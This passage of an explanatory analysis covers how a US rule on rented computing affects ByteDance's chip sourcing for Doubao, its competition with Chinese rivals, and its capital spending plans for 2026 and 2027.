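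Once ByteDance's engineers have adapted Doubao to Huawei's or Cambricon's chips, the company will have less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if the US relaxes its controls. Beijing has wanted Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips, and the American rule strengthens its case. But the Chinese chips still have to work well enough, and ByteDance will presumably keep using Nvidia's where it legally can.

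The rule doesn't obviously weaken ByteDance against its main rivals in China, because they all face the same restrictions. Smaller AI companies with less money may suffer more when chips are scarce. But Alibaba and Baidu have their own chip units, and Huawei, which makes chips that ByteDance needs, also competes with Volcano Engine in cloud computing. If supply became very tight, Huawei would have to choose between selling chips to ByteDance and using them in its own cloud.

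The rule will probably have little effect on ByteDance's capital spending in 2026, because it came into force with only six weeks of the year left and restricts rented computing, which was never part of most capital budgets. In 2027 it could raise capital spending if ByteDance buys more of its own equipment in China to replace what it can no longer rent abroad, or lower it if ByteDance can't get enough chips to spend all of a $100 billion budget.
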